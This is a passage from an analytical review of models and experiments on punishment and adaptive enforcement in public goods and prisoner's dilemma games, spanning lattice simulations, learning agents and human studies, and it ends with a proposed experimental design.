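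But narrowing the target further was worse than supporting the whole border. When the sponsor paid only cooperators with at least two defecting neighbours, cooperation did not spread to the whole lattice and payments had to continue indefinitely.

Punishing harder where defectors are common can work if players don't bear the cost of punishing. *The evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods game with tolerant punishment* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) models an outside institution that fines defectors only in groups with a low average reputation. Players' reputations rise by one each round they contribute and fall by one each round they defect, staying between 0 and 20. Players are more likely to copy neighbours with a high payoff and a high reputation.

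The policy targets areas of long-standing defection so narrowly that it mainly fines groups without an established cooperator. For example, a group with four established defectors, whose reputations are 0, and one established cooperator, whose reputation is 20, has an average reputation of 4. The institution therefore does not fine these defectors even when it fines groups with an average below 4.

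Even so, the fines helped cooperators survive. With a threshold of 1 and no fine, cooperators needed r = 2.8. A fine of 0.25 reduced this to 2.1 and a fine of 0.5 to 1.1, and with a fine of 0.75 they survived even at r = 1. Much of this punishment falls on defectors far from any cooperator, where it probably changes little, but cooperators don't pay for it.

Zhang and colleagues call the policy tolerant because it spares defectors in groups with good reputations. Their results don't show that this tolerance helps. Cooperation increased when they raised the reputation threshold, so that the institution spared fewer groups. Since a higher threshold also means more fines, the comparison cannot separate the effect of where the institution punishes from the effect of how much. The simulations used a lattice of only 60 by 60 players.

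Punishing individuals according to how little they contribute is different from punishing according to how little their neighbourhood cooperates. In Shimao and Nakamaru's model of partial contributions, a strict punisher imposes nearly the full penalty on anyone who contributes less than its threshold and almost none on anyone who contributes more. A graduated punisher reduces the penalty smoothly as the other player's contribution rises. Players began with no contribution and no tendency to punish, and both traits could evolve through small mutations.

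Strict punishment did better on a lattice, but graduated punishment did better when players met random partners each time. Shimao and Nakamaru explain that neighbours who meet repeatedly contribute more to avoid strict punishment, and the thresholds then rise too. Against strangers, a strict punisher often pays the full cost of punishing people it may never meet again, while a graduated punisher spends less on punishing those who contribute a fair amount.

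These simulations favour punishment more than the other lattice models do. A target lost ten times as much as the punisher, and players with low scores were more likely to die and leave an empty site for a neighbour's offspring. Harming a neighbour could therefore benefit the punisher directly, so what a punisher loses by punishing in a hostile neighbourhood matters much less than in Model 2.

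## Enforcement that follows the overall level of cooperation

Norm-responsive punishers judge each group of five separately. Enforcement can also respond to a whole population, as when a government tightens its rules as offences become common and relaxes them once most people comply. Ke and colleagues modelled this in a well-mixed population, where cooperators have no clusters to protect them and no borders to defend. Their equations are simple enough to show when enforcement can be relaxed safely and when relaxing it loses cooperation.

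### Enforcement as a second variable

Players in the model meet in pairs. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. Without enforcement, a defector who meets a cooperator earns T, the temptation to defect, and the cooperator earns S, usually called the sucker's payoff. The strength of enforcement, β, lies between 0 and 1. Enforcement takes a share β of the temptation from the defector and passes a fraction η of that amount to the cooperator:

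- defector who meets a cooperator: (1 − β)T
- cooperator who meets a defector: S + ηβT

At η = 1, the exploited cooperator receives everything taken from the defector, and at η = 0 the cooperator receives nothing. Negative values of η describe enforcement that also harms cooperators, such as a penalty on a whole group.

If x is the share of cooperators, their average lead over defectors is

L = x[1 − (1 − β)T] + (1 − x)(S + ηβT),

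and the two variables change at the rates

dx/dt = x(1 − x)L

dβ/dt = β(1 − β)(1 − x − θx).

Cooperators spread whenever L is positive. Enforcement rises while the share of cooperators is below 1/(1 + θ) and falls while it is above. This threshold is one half when θ = 1, and a larger θ lowers it.

Enforcement is free in this model, and neither T nor S includes a payment for it. The players do not fine one another, so there are no second-order free-riders.

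Because enforcement stands still only at the turning point, any lasting mixture with active enforcement has exactly 1/(1 + θ) cooperators. The payoffs and η determine only how much enforcement it takes to hold the population there:

β* = (T − 1 − Sθ) / (T(1 + ηθ)).

### A case where adaptive enforcement stops halfway

In one example, Ke and colleagues set T = 2, S = −0.6, θ = 1 and η = 0.8. Without enforcement, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With enforcement that follows the level of cooperation, the population settles at β = 4/9 with half of the players cooperating.

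Ke and colleagues do not compare this with constant enforcement, but the comparison follows from their equations if β is held fixed. The cooperators' lead is then

L = x(2β − 1) + (1 − x)(1.6β − 0.6).

When β is at least 0.5 and both strategies are present, neither term is negative and at least one is positive, so cooperators take over from any starting mixture. The table gives the long-run outcome for several fixed levels.

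| Enforcement held fixed at | Share of cooperators in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.375 or less | 0% |
| 0.40 | 17% |
| 4/9 (about 0.44) | 50% |
| 0.48 | 81% |
| 0.50 or more | 100% |

Raising enforcement from 0.44 to 0.50 doubles cooperation. The adaptive rule doesn't keep enforcement at 0.50, because it starts to relax enforcement as soon as more than half of the players cooperate. The average payoff in the adaptive mixture is about 0.56, compared with 1 when everybody cooperates.

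Adding a cost of enforcement would not easily reverse this result. If enforcers paid only when they fined somebody, as peer punishers do, constant enforcement would cost nothing once the defectors had gone, while the adaptive mixture would need fines indefinitely. If enforcement instead had an upkeep of kβ per player, as a police force does, adaptive enforcement would save 0.056k and lose 0.44 in payoff, so it would do better only if k were above 8. Enforcement at half strength would then cost each player more than 4, which is over four times the payoff from full cooperation.

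The adaptive rule does much better at θ = 0.25, where enforcement relaxes only above 80% cooperation. The population settles at that level, with β at about 0.48. Setting a minimum β of 0.5 would also work, and cooperators would take over as they do under constant enforcement.

### When relaxing is safe

If T is above 1, a defector earns more than the cooperators around it once enforcement has gone. The rule keeps relaxing enforcement while cooperation is above the turning point, so full cooperation cannot last. If T is below 1, full cooperation lasts without enforcement.

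In Ke and colleagues' example with T = 0.9, S = −0.6, θ = 1 and η = 0.8, cooperators earn less than defectors when they are rare unless β exceeds 5/6, so cooperation needs strong enforcement to start. Once cooperators make up more than about 86% of the population, they earn more than defectors even without enforcement. The adaptive rule leads to full cooperation, and enforcement then fades away. If maintaining enforcement uses resources, the adaptive rule is clearly better than keeping β above 5/6 permanently.

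With the same payoffs and η = 0.2, the starting point determines whether everybody cooperates and enforcement disappears, or everybody defects with enforcement at its maximum. With η this low, an isolated cooperator among defectors loses 0.42 even at full enforcement, so enforcement cannot restart cooperation after a collapse.

Two outcomes can also arise when enforcement harms cooperators. With T = 2, S = 0.6, θ = 1 and η = −0.4, the population ends up either half cooperating with β at one third or entirely defecting. At η = −0.2, only the half-cooperating mixture is stable. Ke and colleagues also found a mixture that needs no enforcement, because cooperators stay above the turning point when S is positive and T is between 1 and 1 + Sθ.

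Perc and Szolnoki's adaptive punishment also falls to zero, but cooperation survives because the fines do not stop when cooperation reaches a target level, and imitation cannot bring defectors back once they have died out. In Ke and colleagues' equations, a strategy can become very rare but never disappears, so a few defectors always remain and can spread when enforcement weakens.

### Cycles caused by the feedback

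Enforcement in this model responds to cooperation with a delay, so both fluctuate. When cooperators are scarce, enforcement increases until defecting is no longer advantageous. Cooperation then recovers, enforcement weakens, and defectors return before it strengthens again.

In the worked case, the swings die out, each about 30% smaller than the last near the final mixture. Whether they die out depends on η, the share of the fine that goes to the exploited cooperator. The next table uses the same T, S and θ to compare Ke and colleagues' adaptive enforcement with enforcement fixed at 0.9. The outcomes for fixed enforcement are again calculated from their equations.

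| η | Adaptive enforcement | Enforcement fixed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Everybody defects, with enforcement at its maximum | Everybody cooperates if more than 23% do at the start |
| 0.4 | Swings that keep growing | Everybody cooperates |
| 0.6 | Swings of constant size | Everybody cooperates |
| 0.8 | Half cooperate, with enforcement at 4/9 | Everybody cooperates |

Ke and colleagues describe the swings in the region that includes η = 0.4 as limit cycles, which are fixed loops that nearby paths approach. Their equations rule this out. Dividing both rates of change by x(1 − x)β(1 − β)(η + (1 − η)x) alters the speed of every path but not its shape. For positive η, the divergence of the new flow (the rate at which it expands small areas) is

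−[S + η(T − 1)] / [β(1 − β)(η + (1 − η)x)²].

This expression has the same sign everywhere, so the flow either expands all areas or shrinks all of them. A closed loop would have to enclose an area of constant size, so loops can exist only when S + η(T − 1) is zero, which happens at η = 0.6 in this example. At η = 0.4 the flow expands areas, and each swing takes the population closer to universal defection and then closer to universal cooperation than the one before. In a finite population, chance would eventually eliminate one of the strategies during an extreme swing.

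At η = 0.2, the swings end in the collapse of cooperation. Once cooperators fall below about a sixth of the population, even maximum enforcement cannot bring them back. Constant enforcement at 0.9 would have kept a population that started with half cooperators well above that level.

### How strongly punishers should respond

In Ke and colleagues' model, θ sets when enforcement relaxes, but no parameter sets how strongly it responds. *Cooperator-driven and defector-driven punishments* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2019) varies this strength directly, using punishers who respond to the make-up of their own group. Cooperator-driven punishers punish with probability A times the share of contributors in the group, and defector-driven punishers with probability A times the share of defectors. The feedback sensitivity A lies between 0 and 1. As under probabilistic sharing, each defector pays one fine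 if anybody punishes, and the punishers split a cost equal to the total fines.

In a well-mixed population, a higher A always helped punishers, although the benefit levelled off. Punishers facing only defectors still needed to start as more than half of the population, as expected when punishers together lose as much payoff as defectors do. The two kinds of punisher together protected cooperation better than either did alone, because one is active when contributors are common and the other when they are rare.

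Cui and colleagues then used a lattice on which every player has six neighbours and plays in groups of seven, and found that punishers did best at an intermediate sensitivity. With r = 4 and a fine of 1, cooperator-driven punishers facing only defectors died out at A = 0.14 because they punished too little. They expanded at A = 0.26, but at A = 0.92 the cost of punishing shrank their clusters.

A calculation from the payoff rule suggests why. The table shows how much punishment changes the punishers' average lead over defectors in one group where all contributors are cooperator-driven punishers.

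| Punishers in a group of seven | A = 0.14 | A = 0.26 | A = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.26 |
| 6 | +0.45 | +0.65 | +0.83 |

At A = 0.26, a defector facing six punishers already pays the fine 78% of the time, so greater sensitivity can add little, while a lone punisher's expected cost keeps rising in proportion to A. On a lattice, punishers at the tips of a cluster share some groups with many defectors, and Cui and colleagues found that these exposed players determine whether the cluster grows. Such groups are rare in a well-mixed population that already has a majority of punishers, so they matter less there.

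Defector-driven punishers were weaker on the lattice. Each time a contributor is lost, they punish more often and at a higher cost, which lowers their payoff and makes them lose more territory. This supports the earlier finding that norm-responsive punishers should double their fines where contributors are in the majority.

When plain cooperators were also present, they could coexist with cooperator-driven punishers at higher sensitivities. These second-order free-riders formed a layer around the punishers' clusters that kept defectors away, and the punishers' fines in turn weakened the defectors facing the layer.

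The parameter A controls both how steeply punishment responds and how much of it there is, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues' random punishers used no feedback and still did better than constant ones, so the best value of A may be the one that produces the best amount of punishment. A fixed probability of punishing, set to produce the same average number of fines, would have tested this. Cui and colleagues report that punishers who act whenever a defector is present were negligible beside the responsive ones, but they give no figures.

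They intend cooperator-driven punishment to represent industries that regulate themselves and defector-driven punishment to represent government regulation. Their example is the 2007–2009 financial crisis, when the US brokerage industry's own regulator took fewer disciplinary actions and the government intervened more often. The number of offenders is unknown, as they acknowledge, so the figures cannot show what either regulator was responding to.

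### Feedback through the shared fund

Feedback can act on the public good itself while fines stay the same. In *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment*, Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025) model a population that includes steady punishers and let the synergy factor rise with the share of contributors, from a baseline r₀ by up to k. This share is measured across the whole well-mixed population under global feedback and within the group under local feedback.

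Universal defection remained stable in every version, but the versions differed in the share of punishers that a population of contributors needs to keep defectors out. The table shows this share, calculated from their formulas, for groups of five with a fine of 0.1 and k = 0.5.

| Baseline synergy factor | No feedback | Global feedback | Local feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 75% | 50% | 30% |
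| 4.3 | 35% | 10% | 0% |

At a baseline of 4.3, local feedback lets plain cooperators resist defectors without any punishers. A defector who joins four contributors withholds its own contribution and lowers the factor that multiplies theirs, so it earns 0.04 less than it would by contributing. Under global feedback, one player's choice hardly affects the factor, and a defector still earns 0.04 more than it would by contributing.

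Comparing the feedback rules with no feedback favours them, because feedback can only raise the synergy factor. A better benchmark is a constant factor of r₀ + k, the value that both rules reach when everybody contributes. Global feedback has no advantage over this benchmark. A constant factor of 4.8 requires 10% punishers, as global feedback does, and it is higher than the global-feedback factor until everybody contributes. Local feedback still does better than the benchmark, so its benefit comes from the response and not just from a larger fund.

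Wang and colleagues say that feedback partly relieves the second-order free-rider problem by reducing the need for punishers. In their equations, a plain cooperator has the same advantage over a punisher with or without feedback.

In *Dynamic incentives and environmental feedback in public goods games*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to the square lattice, with groups of five and K = 0.5. Each group's fund pays all its members the same bonus, between 0 and 1, whether or not they contribute. The bonus rises by a small step when the number of contributors exceeds an expected level and falls when the number is below that level. There is no punishment, and nobody pays for the bonus.

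Feedback let cooperators survive below the usual threshold of about 3.75. Larger steps strengthened this effect up to a step size of about 0.1, beyond which further increases made little difference. Raising the expected number of contributors from one to four increased cooperation, a result Hu and colleagues call counterintuitive.

The rule probably explains this. When the expected number is one, the bonus rises in nearly every group, so it helps defectors on the border as much as cooperators. When the expected number is four, the bonus rises only in groups where all five members contribute, so no defector is present when it rises. A defector can still benefit, because the bonus stays the same after one member defects and begins to fall only after a second does. When the expected number is five, no group can exceed it, so the bonus never rises and the game is the standard one.

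Hu and colleagues compared their bonus with a game that had no bonus. They did not test a constant bonus, which would give every player the same extra income and so could not change who copies whom. The gain must therefore come from how the bonus varies between groups.

### Learning agents with adjustable fines

Two studies from 2026 apply adjustable fines to agents that learn from their own rewards. In both, a formula sets the fines, so neither tests whether agents would learn to punish on their own.

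*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* divides the game into windows of time. An agent that detects a defection punishes it with a probability equal to 1 minus the share of past windows in which its punishment failed. Punishment fails in a window if the other player defects more than a negligible amount and those defections either have not fallen since the previous window or have stayed close to their average. Against a player who always defects, the probability of punishment falls towards zero.

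Unlike Perc and Szolnoki's rule, this one saves the punisher money when fines fail, but a defector who ignores them for long enough escapes punishment. Agents trained against one another did not exploit this weakness in the study's four games.

The study includes a direct test against a fixed rule, an otherwise identical agent whose probability of punishing is always 1. It also tests an agent whose network for detecting defections is untrained. The table gives the total reward the agents collected from each game, before fines and their costs.

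| Game | Adaptive probability | Probability fixed at 1 | Untrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting coins, where taking the other player's coins hurts it | 24.63 | 24.62 | 0.01 |
| Clearing snow that blocks everybody | 119.6 | 119.5 | 31.8 |
| Hunting stags together or hares alone | 18.960 | 18.959 | 0.01 |
| Gathering berries, some of which damage the common supply | 439.3 | 438.8 | 60.6 |

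The adaptive probability raised rewards by less than 0.2% in every game, whereas an accurate detector made a much larger difference. Agents that face a fixed threat learn to stop defecting, so there is soon little defection left to punish under either rule. The adaptive rule reduced punishment only against opponents programmed to defect or to act at random, which do not respond to fines. Against those opponents, the fixed rule kept punishing often and lost reward by doing so.

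The study's theoretical part also supports fixed punishment more than adaptive punishment. It proves that agents in a repeated public goods game, with groups of five and r = 3, come to cooperate when the fine exceeds 0.1. The proof assumes that a defector receives the full fine from each of the other four, which holds when the probability of punishment is 1. In simulations, all agents cooperated at fines of 0.3 or more, at every cost to the punisher up to 1.4. A fine of 0.2 worked only when that cost was 0.4 or less.

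*LMFPPO-UBP* places learning agents on a 200 by 200 lattice and fines each defector an amount p for every neighbour who cooperates. Cooperators pay nothing. The study compares this rule with the same learning method without fines, a standard learning method that lacks information about neighbours, Q-learning, and the usual imitation of higher earners. None of these includes a fixed fine.

At p = 0.5, the fines reduced the synergy factor at which learners began to cooperate from 5.0 to 4.3. Simple arithmetic explains most of this reduction. A defector gains 5 − r over its five groups by not contributing, but loses 2p in fines when half of its neighbours cooperate. The advantage of defecting therefore disappears at r = 5 − 2p, which is 4.0 at p = 0.5. The thresholds at p = 0.1 and p = 0.3 were 4.9 and 4.5, close to the calculated 4.8 and 4.4. At p = 1.1 the results were erratic, with full cooperation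 at r = 3.0 and none at r = 3.1.

Imitators cooperated more than these learners in part of the range, even without punishment. At r = 4.0 and p = 0.5, all the learners defected, although the imitation rule lets clusters of cooperators survive on a lattice when r is above 3.74. In the study's own comparison at r = 4.3, about 68% of the imitators cooperated without fines. Learners who respond directly to their own rewards lose much of the advantage that imitators get from clustering.

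A fixed fine of 1 per defector would equal the adjustable fine at p = 0.5 for a defector with two cooperating neighbours. The fixed fine would make contributing the better choice at any r above 4, whatever the neighbours did, but the adjustable fine falls to zero for a defector surrounded by other defectors. Cooperators would gain nothing from sparing that defector, because punishment does not reduce their payoffs in this model.

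## What experiments with people say about the models' assumptions

In the lattice models, players copy neighbours who earn more, clusters protect cooperators, and under some rules punishers adjust their fines to what happens around them. Experimenters have tested these assumptions on people, usually one at a time. Most tests on networks use the prisoner's dilemma, and each participant chooses one action towards all neighbours. A cooperator then pays once and several neighbours benefit, much as in a public goods game.

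### Whether people copy whoever earns more

In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) placed 625 Spanish students on a 25 by 25 lattice with four neighbours each. Another 604 played on a network where each had 2 to 16 neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. After each round, the students saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs.

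Simulated imitators reach high levels of cooperation at these payoffs. Among the students, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30%, and the curves for the two networks were nearly identical. The largest payoff difference that students could see around them did not predict what they did next. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate when many neighbours had, and may have been less likely.

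This pattern is called moody conditional cooperation. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulated agents that followed it instead of imitating others, and cooperation reached the same level on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested imitation more directly. They ran nine sessions of 50 rounds, each with 16 participants on a 4 by 4 lattice. In five sessions, participants saw their neighbours' earnings, and in the other four they saw only their neighbours' choices. Overall cooperation was about the same in both conditions, but participants who saw large payoff differences reacted to them.

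In a model fitted to the participants' choices, they changed their action about 29% of the time when there was no payoff difference, whether or not they had payoff information. When a neighbour earned 10 points more, they changed it about 35% of the time without payoff information and 44% with it. Under the lattice models' imitation rule with K = 0.5, a player would copy such a neighbour almost every time. Matching the participants' weaker response would require a K of about 16, in a game where payoffs ranged from 0 to 24.

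People may therefore imitate success, but much less reliably than simulated players do. This is a problem for the models because clustering stops helping cooperators when payoffs have little influence on who copies whom. The evidence for imitation is also weaker than the reported significance suggests, because Grujić and Lenaerts treated every decision as independent although the 16 players in a session influenced one another. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) found only borderline signs of imitation in earlier data from 400 players.

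### Whether clusters protect cooperators

The 2012 result did not settle whether networks can help people cooperate. The students played with changing neighbours only after 51 rounds with fixed ones, when cooperation had already collapsed, so the comparison between the two is weak. Each network was also run only once.

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argued in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* that most earlier experiments had used payoffs at which theory predicts no benefit to cooperation from network structure. The theory requires the ratio of benefit to cost per neighbour to exceed the number of neighbours, which means the benefit from one cooperating neighbour must exceed the whole cost of cooperating.

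In one study, 109 students played on rings with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6. Cooperation stayed high over 50 rounds when neighbours were fixed and declined when positions changed every round. In a second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played with ratios of 2, 4 and 6 and with two, four and six neighbours. Over 15 rounds, cooperation stabilised where the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours and kept falling elsewhere. Cooperators formed clusters only where cooperation stabilised.

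The same condition can be worked out for the spatial public goods game. A cooperator contributes 5 in total across its five groups and gets r back from those contributions. Each cooperating neighbour adds 2r/5, because the two share two groups. With one such neighbour, a cooperator therefore gets back more than it contributes when r exceeds about 3.57. This is close to the simulated survival threshold of 3.74, though that may be a coincidence. If people followed this condition, fixed neighbours alone would not keep them cooperating at r = 2.8, where adaptive punishment won in simulation.

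Later results fit the condition poorly. Grujić and Lenaerts chose payoffs with a ratio of 5 for four neighbours and expected 45% to 60% cooperation, but it fell to between 30% and 40%, and defectors earned more than cooperators. Their lattice had 16 players, which left little room for clusters and may be part of the reason. *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments* (Li, Jusup and colleagues, 2018) found that fixed neighbours raised cooperation even where the condition narrowly fails. On a ring with two neighbours each, switching from defection to cooperation lowered a player's own payoff by 2 per neighbour and raised that neighbour's by 4, a ratio of exactly 2. Median cooperation was 38% with fixed neighbours and 4% when neighbours changed every round. With four fixed neighbours it was only 9%.

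### Defections that nobody copied

Unlike simulated players, people also switch to a strategy that none of their neighbours uses. In Rand and colleagues' online experiment, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated still defected 5.1% of the time when conditions favoured cooperation, and 14.1% of the time otherwise. In Helbing and colleagues' simulations, steady punishers lost to defectors once random switching reached about 1%.

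Such defections would also affect the adaptive rule. Its fines build up wherever each site loses a cooperator more often than about once every 24 rounds, and at a rate of 5.1%, a cooperator defects about once every 20 rounds. If people followed the rule and treated every new defector as a takeover, fines would keep building up deep inside cooperative areas, where they fade to zero in the simulations. The threat of fines might make these defections rarer, but Rand and colleagues' participants could not punish, so their data cannot show whether it would.

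### Clustering and punishment together

Li, Jusup and colleagues also ran their ring experiment with punishment available, which cost the punisher 1 and took 4 from the target. The table gives medians for participants with two neighbours each.

| Treatment | Cooperation | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours change every round | 4% | 0.62 |
| Fixed neighbours | 38% | 1.52 |
| Fixed neighbours, punishment available | 37% | 0.58 |

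In an experiment by Li, Jusup and colleagues, punishment did not increase cooperation, and it cancelled the gain in payoffs from having fixed neighbours. Cooperators also clustered less. The researchers suggest that targets saw punishment as an attack rather than a request to cooperate.

In each round, participants could cooperate, defect or punish, but they could not both cooperate and punish, as punishers in the lattice models do. They could also punish cooperators, and they mostly punished instead of defecting. The result shows that adding a costly sanction to a network can backfire with people, but it gives little evidence of how a rule that fined only defectors would work.

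### Whether punishers respond to what others do

Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2021), in *Do descriptive social norms drive peer punishment?*, measured how people adjust their punishment. They paired 999 Americans online for a single prisoner's dilemma. Participants could then spend up to 10 points on punishing a partner who defected, and each point took 3 from the partner. Before learning what the partner had done, they stated how much they would spend in several situations, which differed in how many of a reference group of 50 earlier players had cooperated or, in a second experiment, in how severely the group had punished. The reference group did not affect anyone's payoff.

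The table converts the results to shares of all participants and sets each type beside the simulated rule it most resembles.

| Response | Share of participants | Similar rule |
|---|---|---|
| Punish equally at every level of cooperation | 19% | Steady punishment |
| Punish more when more others cooperate | 22% | Norm-responsive punishment, Model 1 |
| Punish less when more others cooperate | 12% | Norm-responsive punishment, Model 2 |
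| Never punish, whatever the level of cooperation | 36% | Plain cooperators or defectors |
| Punish more when others punish more (second experiment) | 25% | Conditional punishment |

Participants who adjusted their punishment to the reference group's behavior changed it a lot. Those who punished more when cooperation was common spent 1.6 points on average if fewer than 5% of the group had cooperated and 6.3 if more than 95% had. Those who followed others' punishment increased their spending from 0.8 to 6.5 points as others punished more. The reference group's behavior did not affect payoffs, so a wish to share the cost of punishing cannot explain these responses. That wish may also matter in games where several people can punish the same person, since Molleman, Kölle and colleagues found that many people prefer coordinated punishment.

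The conditional and norm-responsive rules each describe some people, but neither describes a majority. Li, Molleman and van Dolder also built a model in which agents meet at random and never change how they punish. Norm enforcers, who punish more when others cooperate, kept cooperation stable once it existed, while conformist punishers, who follow others' punishment, helped it start. Cooperation prevails in the long run if the share of steady punishers plus half the share of these two types exceeds one half. The measured shares would add up to only about 0.43, even if norm enforcers and conformists were entirely different people. The simulations that reached high cooperation assumed 30% steady punishers, compared with 19% in the experiment.

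Participants knew only the current level of cooperation or punishment, not whether it was rising or falling. The experiment therefore does not show whether people respond to recent losses of cooperators, as the adaptive rule does.

### When severe fines are worth it

Harsher fines may not help if cooperation is already common. Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013), in *If Cooperation is Likely Punish Mildly*, tested this with students playing the snowdrift game in groups of five. In the two-player version, drivers stuck behind a snowdrift can each shovel or wait. Both get home if either shovels, so shovelling alone is better than waiting when the other driver waits, whereas contributing alone in the public goods game is worse than not contributing.

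Cooperators could pay 1 to fine the defectors in their group. The fine was 2 in some sessions and 4 in others. Jiang and colleagues compared a low cost of cooperating (a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.2) with a high one (0.8). The table gives the most common number of cooperators in a group.

| Cost of cooperating | No punishment | Fine of 2 | Fine of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| High | 1 | 2 | 3 |

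When cooperating cost little, both fines worked equally well, but average payoffs were lower under the severe fine (95% confidence interval 3.09 to 3.40) than under the mild one (3.41 to 3.56). When cooperating was expensive, only the severe fine raised payoffs. The mild fine increased cooperation but left players with less than they had without punishment.

Punishers paid 1 whichever fine applied, so the severe fine cost half as much per point taken, an advantage it would lack in the lattice models. If the cost had risen with the fine, as it does at a fixed cost ratio, severe punishment would have done worse. The experiment gives some support to keeping fines low where cooperation is safe. But the danger to cooperation came from the payoffs, which stayed fixed throughout a session, not from spreading defectors.

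### How much the setting matters

In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), Alsobay, Rand and colleagues varied 14 features of the game at once. They tested 360 conditions in pairs that differed only in whether participants could punish, and collected 147,618 decisions from 7,100 people. The first 320 conditions had one group each. They then ran 40 new conditions with 8 to 12 groups each to check the patterns from the first 320.

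Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what participants could give in the first wave, and from 74% to 82% in the second. But average earnings, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 that everybody does, fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second. Across individual settings in the second wave, the effect on earnings ranged from a fall of 44% (0.72 to 0.40) to a rise of 29% (0.63 to 0.81). Some of this spread is due to chance, and Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between settings explain about a third of it.

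They trained a statistical model on the first wave to predict earnings with punishment in the second. It explained 53% of the variation, while the averaged forecasts of 53 academics explained only 2%. To find out which features mattered, they shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error | Effect on earnings with punishment |
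|---|---|---|
| Participants can chat | 60% | Positive |
| Money starts in the shared fund and participants withdraw it | 18% | Positive if they can withdraw part of it, negative if they must withdraw all or nothing |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Longer games help only if participants can chat |
| Participants can also reward | 4.6% | Positive |
| Loss to the target per coin spent | Close to 0 | Little |

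In the experiment, targets lost between 1 and 4 coins for each coin spent on punishing them, so the cost ratio ranged from 0.25 to 1. As the last row shows, this ratio barely helped to predict the outcome, whereas in Perc and Szolnoki's phase diagrams it decides whether cooperators can survive at low synergy factors. Alsobay and colleagues caution that their model may have overfitted the first wave on this point.

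The participants also cooperated far more than the simulated players would. They got back at most 0.7 of each contribution, equivalent to r = 3.5 in a group of five, but still contributed 73% without punishment. At that synergy factor, simulated cooperators die out without punishment, even on a lattice. Because people already cooperated so much, punishment had less to add and its costs mattered more. All members of a group played together, so the experiment cannot test whether fines work better at a border.

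### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared a fixed fine with one that rises after defectors spread, but *Deterrence or Punishment?* (2026) compares three fixed schemes in a repeated public goods game. They range from rare large fines to frequent small ones, with the same expected punishment in each. All three increased cooperation, and the middle scheme increased it most. Participants responded mainly to the threat of punishment and less to being fined. Simulated imitators respond only to payoffs that players have already received, so a threat has no effect on them. With people, a steady fine that everyone knows about might deter defection and then cost almost nothing, which would remove much of the adaptive rule's advantage.

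A direct test would place people on lattices or rings with fixed neighbours and let a computer apply the fines, charging cooperators for them. One treatment would use a steady fine and another the adaptive rule. A third would replay the sequence of fines from an adaptive group in a different group, regardless of what that group's players did. If the adaptive rule did better than this third treatment, the timing of the fines would explain the difference, because total spending would be similar.

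The experimenters would need to record every switch between cooperating and defecting, where it happened, and whether any neighbour was already defecting. These records would distinguish defection that spreads between neighbours from defection that arises spontaneously. The experimenters would also need to total what punishers paid and what defectors lost. Participants would have to keep playing after defection had become rare, to show whether cooperation lasts once adaptive fines have faded. Each network would count as one observation, so the test would need many networks.

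A cheaper first step could adapt the design of Li, Molleman and van Dolder. Researchers would tell participants that 60% of a reference group cooperated and that the figure had recently been 80%, 60% or 40%, then ask how much they would punish a defector. If participants punished most after a fall from 80%, they would be responding to the spread of defection itself, as the adaptive rule assumes.
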